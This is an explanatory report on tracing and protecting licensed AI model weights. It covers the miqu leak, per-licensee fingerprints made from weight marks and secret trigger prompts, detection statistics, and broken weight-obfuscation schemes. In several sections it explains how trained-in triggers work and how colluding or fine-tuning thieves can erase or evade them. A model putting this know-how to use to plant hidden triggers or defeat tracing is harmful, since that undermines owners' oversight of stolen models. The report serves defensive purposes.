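An early customer of Mistral, a French developer, became the source of a leak despite contracts and export rules. On or about 28 January 2024, according to VentureBeat, a user called Miqu Dev posted the files of a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. The same day, an anonymous user posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer, in a post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024). He wrote that the files were a quantised and watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 so it could quickly start working with a few customers.

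Outsiders suspected that the model was Mistral's before Mensch confirmed it. They based this on the uploader's statement that it used Mistral's prompt format and a guess that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", not on the watermark. Mensch did not name the customer or say whether the watermark had helped identify them, so the case provides little evidence of how well watermarks work.

Mistral made no apparent attempt to have the files removed, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mensch instead proposed an edit to the model's page, preserved on Hugging Face as *Might consider attribution*. Ten months later, miqudev's page, *miqu-1-70b*, still listed three versions of 25.5 to 48.8 GB. Other users had converted the weights to a 16-bit format and, as Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF* records, stacked overlapping groups of layers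 into a larger model. Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old, but a developer that lost its best model could not.

No later case of a licensee leaking a frontier developer's weights appears to be public. Fortune (2026) reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos had leaked while about 40 companies were testing it, but this appears to have been unauthorised use of a hosted model. David Lindner, a security chief whom Fortune interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at those companies probably had access. In November 2026 an anonymous user, burner22, claimed in *numbat* to have uploaded part of an unfinished Anthropic model. The claim is unverified and describes a theft from the developer during training rather than a leak by a licensee.

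### Giving each licensee a different copy

A model fingerprint is a feature of a model's weights or behaviour that lets someone recognise a copy. To trace a leak to one licensee, the developer has to put a different fingerprint in each copy it delivers. Each licensee's files then have different hashes, so each contract must name its own manifest, and each acceptance test must run on the fingerprinted copy.

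One method marks the weights directly. The developer secretly picks a million of the example model's trillion weights. For each licensee, it draws a random list of ups and downs, one for each chosen weight, and moves each weight one small step in the listed direction. The changes are too small to noticeably affect the model's answers.

If a suspect copy turns up, the developer subtracts the unmarked original and compares the differences with each licensee's list. An innocent licensee's list matches about half of them, and almost never more than 50.3 percent by chance. An unmodified leaked copy fully matches the list of the licensee it was issued to. Even if later changes to the weights reduce the match to 51 percent, the developer can be confident about the source. But the developer needs the leaked files, which a thief who sells access through an API will not provide.

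For that situation, the developer can train each copy to give particular answers to secret prompts. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on pairs of a secret prompt, called a key, and a response. Anyone who knows a key can test a suspect model by sending it the key in an ordinary request. Proving a match in public reveals the pair, and other thieves can then block that prompt. The developer therefore needs many pairs and a way to add them without making the model worse.

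### The chance of accusing the wrong licensee

Suppose the developer has ten licensees and writes 32 secret prompts. For each licensee and each prompt, it draws the response at random from a list of 16 unusual words. It then trains each licensee's copy to give the responses drawn for it, and gives an auditor a commitment to all ten sets of responses.

A suspect model then appears online. The developer sends it the 32 prompts and counts how many answers match each licensee's list. An innocent licensee's list matches any given answer with a chance of 1 in 16, so it matches two answers on average. This is true whatever the suspect model is, because the developer drew the words without knowing how that model would answer. If the developer accuses a licensee only when at least 12 answers match, the chance of a false match with one innocent list is

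Σ C(32, *j*) (1/16)^*j* (15/16)^(32 − *j*), summed from *j* = 12 to 32,

which is about 1 in 4 million.

If the thief has trained the model further and each response has a 50 percent chance of surviving that training, about 17 responses will still match the leaker's list, and the leaker will escape identification about 2.5 percent of the time.

The chance of a false match also rises with the number of tests. A developer that checks 10,000 models on the internet against ten lists makes 100,000 comparisons, and its chance of at least one false match is about 2.4 percent. Requiring 16 matches would cut that to about 1 in 800,000, but the leaker in this example would then escape detection about 30 percent of the time. The parties should write the number of prompts and the threshold into the contract, so that the developer can't choose a convenient threshold after seeing the results.

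This calculation covers only coincidental matches. A correct match identifies which copy leaked but doesn't show who leaked it, and the copy may have been stolen from the licensee. The developer also has every copy, so a dishonest or careless employee there could leak one and the licensee would be blamed. An auditor could reduce that risk by marking the copies and keeping the lists secret from the developer, but the developer would then have to let the auditor read the weights.

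Fingerprints that nobody added deliberately are more likely to lead to false accusations. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compared how widely the weights vary in different parts of two models, and presented Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE as a possible unauthorised derivative of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Huawei denied this. USC INK Lab, a research group at the University of Southern California, warns in its slides that models with similar architectures and training data can behave almost identically without any copying, and that watermarks can carry over to a model trained on another model's answers. A match in behaviour may therefore show that someone copied the answers, not the weights.

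A natural fingerprint also can't tell licensees apart, because every copy of the model has it. Its main use is to establish that a suspect model came from the developer. The added marks can then narrow down the source.

### How well the marks survive

A thief may fine-tune a stolen model, quantize it or merge it with another to improve it or hide where it came from. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), which generates the fingerprint's weights from a text description, reports that its fingerprints still worked after quantization. Most of its marked models also kept nearly all of their fingerprints after further training on a set of general instructions and a medical dataset.

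Other results depend more on the method. *CTCC* (2025) compared its fingerprint, whose secret trigger is spread over several turns of a conversation, with earlier ones. One of these, ProFlingo, held up better under further training and merging but poorly under pruning, which deletes part of a model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested natural fingerprints and found that two methods based on the weights lost much of their similarity score on some fine-tuned models, while the paper's own method stayed close to the maximum of 1 on all of them. Two other methods it tested kept relatively high scores after quantization.

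Most of these results come from researchers testing their own inventions. The models are also small. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), for example, uses models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. A developer would need to test its marks on the actual model before delivery, and it could borrow the researchers' procedures. *From Bits to Beliefs* varies the marked model's share of a merged model from 10 to 90 percent and quantizes the marked model to 8 and 4 bits. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains its marked models further on four datasets, including maths problems and conversations in French. *From Construction to Injection* (2025) uses the highest learning rates at which training stays stable, which is a harsher test of the marks, and repeats every secret prompt 50 times.

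Failing to detect a fingerprint doesn't clear a licensee, because attackers can remove some fingerprints while leaving the model useful. USC INK Lab lists this among the field's open problems. *EverTracer* (2025), which recognises a model by texts it was trained to memorise, acknowledges that nobody had systematically studied attacks designed to erase such memories. The method also needs token probabilities, which a thief's API may not supply.

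### When licensees combine their copies

Marks are weaker evidence when several licensees cooperate. Two licensees that compare their files can see where they differ, which reveals some of the marks. If they average their weights, each mark remains at half strength, or at a tenth with ten licensees. The developer may still detect all ten because it has a million marked weights to compare, but further training can then obscure the marks more easily. Secret prompts give less predictable results because the merged model might give one licensee's response, another's, or neither.

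*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* includes a defence against such collusion. An older approach comes from research on pirated films and software, in which each customer's marks form a code that overlaps with other customers' codes in a carefully chosen way. In 2003 the mathematician Gábor Tardos gave a construction that catches at least one member of a group of up to *c* colluders. Its length is

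*m* = 100*c*² ln(1/ε),

with the logarithm rounded up, where ε is the chance of accusing a particular innocent customer. For three colluders and a chance of one in a million, the code needs 12,600 marks. For ten colluders, it needs 140,000.

The example model's weights have plenty of room for either code, but 12,600 secret prompts would be a lot to train into each copy. The construction also assumes that colluders don't change any mark that is the same in all their copies. A film pirate may be unable to find those marks, but a licensee doesn't need to find them, because training the whole model a little further can disturb them. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply directly to weights.

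### Releasing altered weights

Tracing only helps after a leak. Some researchers have instead tried to release weights that a licensee can run but cannot turn back into the originals. *Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposed one such method, TaylorMLP.

Parts of a language model pass numbers through a fixed curve, the activation function, and then multiply the results by weights. TaylorMLP replaces the curve with a Taylor series, which approximates it by adding up successive powers. For a single input *z*, the calculation becomes

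*y* ≈ Θ₀ + Θ₁(*z* − *z*₀) + Θ₂(*z* − *z*₀)² + …,

where *z*₀ is a value near the middle of the usual range. The developer releases the coefficients Θ, which mix the weights with properties of the curve, and keeps the weights themselves. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues protected 1.31 billion this way and left the others as they were.

Longer series are more accurate but slower. With powers up to the fourth, the Llama model kept its average score of 44 percent on four tests but took 4.3 times as long per token, and with powers up to the eighth, it took more than ten times as long. Wang and colleagues presented the delay as a benefit, because a customer could try the model on private data but would need the developer's permission, and the original weights, to use it at scale. A licensee could conveniently use such a trial as an acceptance test before paying.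 The protection depended on their claim that nobody could feasibly reconstruct the weights from the coefficients.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, objected that nobody had defined what such a scheme must prevent. They wrote three definitions, each as a game against an attacker who has the released version:

- In the weight-recovery game, the attacker wins by producing weights very close to the originals.
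- In the efficient-inference game, the attacker wins by getting the same answers with less computation than the released version needs.
- In the indistinguishability game, the attacker sees two different sets of original weights, trained on the same data, and wins by telling which one the released version came from.

A scheme is secure in one of these senses if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible advantage. Yang and colleagues proved that an attacker who can efficiently recover the weights can also win the other two games. Preventing recovery is therefore necessary but not sufficient. For instance, an attacker might speed up the released version by quantizing it, without learning the original weights.

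TaylorMLP failed even the weight-recovery test. In six models with up to 13 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues recovered at least 99.76 percent of the protected parameters to within 1 percent of their original values. Recovery for the largest model took less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer. A developer that had already released a model protected with TaylorMLP could not replace the copies people had downloaded.

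This result applies only to TaylorMLP. Yang and colleagues ask future designers to state their security goals, prove that the scheme meets them under stated assumptions, and let others attack it before anyone relies on it. Existing cryptographic methods offer such proofs but are far too slow for large models. *CloakLM*, which scatters weights around a processor's memory, explicitly aims for "cost imposition, not secrecy", and offers no protection against someone who controls the operating system, as a licensee often does. Even a perfect scheme would leave the licensee with a working, though slower, model that it could pass on to others.

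### Why nobody can prove deletion

When a licence for readable weights ends, the developer will want the licensee to delete them, but no deletion procedure can prove that all copies are gone. A licensee could first hide a copy on a drive (a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte). It could then follow the developer's procedure exactly, wiping its servers, answering every question and signing every form. The developer would receive the same evidence as it would from an honest licensee.

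A licensee can prove that a single device no longer holds the weights. In 2010 the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed that a verifier fill a device's entire memory with random data and then check that the device still has it. A 2 TB drive filled this way has no room for the example model. But the verifier must know the drive's true capacity and make sure that the device isn't fetching the answers from another machine, and the test covers only that drive.

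If the licensee has only ever had an encrypted copy of the weights, the best substitute for provable deletion is to destroy the key. The encrypted copy can then stay where it is. The leases used for key revocation can make the machines erase whatever is still in memory. If any three of five custodians can restore the key, at least three of them must destroy their shares. These steps don't rule out that a forgotten backup of the key exists or that someone extracted the weights while the model was running.

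Once the weights have been readable, the parties can have witnesses check the drives' serial numbers against the chain-of-custody record and watch the drives go through a shredder. Overwriting is less reliable for solid-state drives because they keep spare storage areas that ordinary commands don't reach. A shredder made for hard disks may also leave a small memory chip intact. The witnesses can confirm what happened to the drives they saw, but not that the licensee brought every drive.

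A signed certificate of deletion covers more copies but provides weaker evidence. An officer of the licensee states that the company has deleted every copy, including backups, quantized versions and fine-tuned models that contain the weights. The certificate makes a false statement easier to punish, and a careful officer will have someone search for copies before signing. But the officer may not know about an engineer's private copy. Companies often keep backups that they cannot edit, so the certificate should include the date when the last one expires.

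The developer can use its audit rights to check the certificate. An auditor can search the licensee's storage, compare backup records with the certificate and check the network logs for large transfers. Searching for the original hashes finds only exact copies, so the auditor should also look for unexplained large files and test any suspicious ones for the fingerprint. If one of the licensee's 500 drives holds a hidden copy, an auditor who examines 50 at random has a 10 percent chance of finding it. The sample will not include drives the licensee left off its inventory, and someone who controls the logs may have altered them.

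If a copy with the licensee's marks appears online a year after the deletion certificate, the developer has good evidence that somebody kept or stole one. The licensee can reply that a thief took it before the deletion. Using different marks in each update would narrow down when the copy was taken, since a leaked copy with the final version's marks cannot have been stolen before that version arrived.
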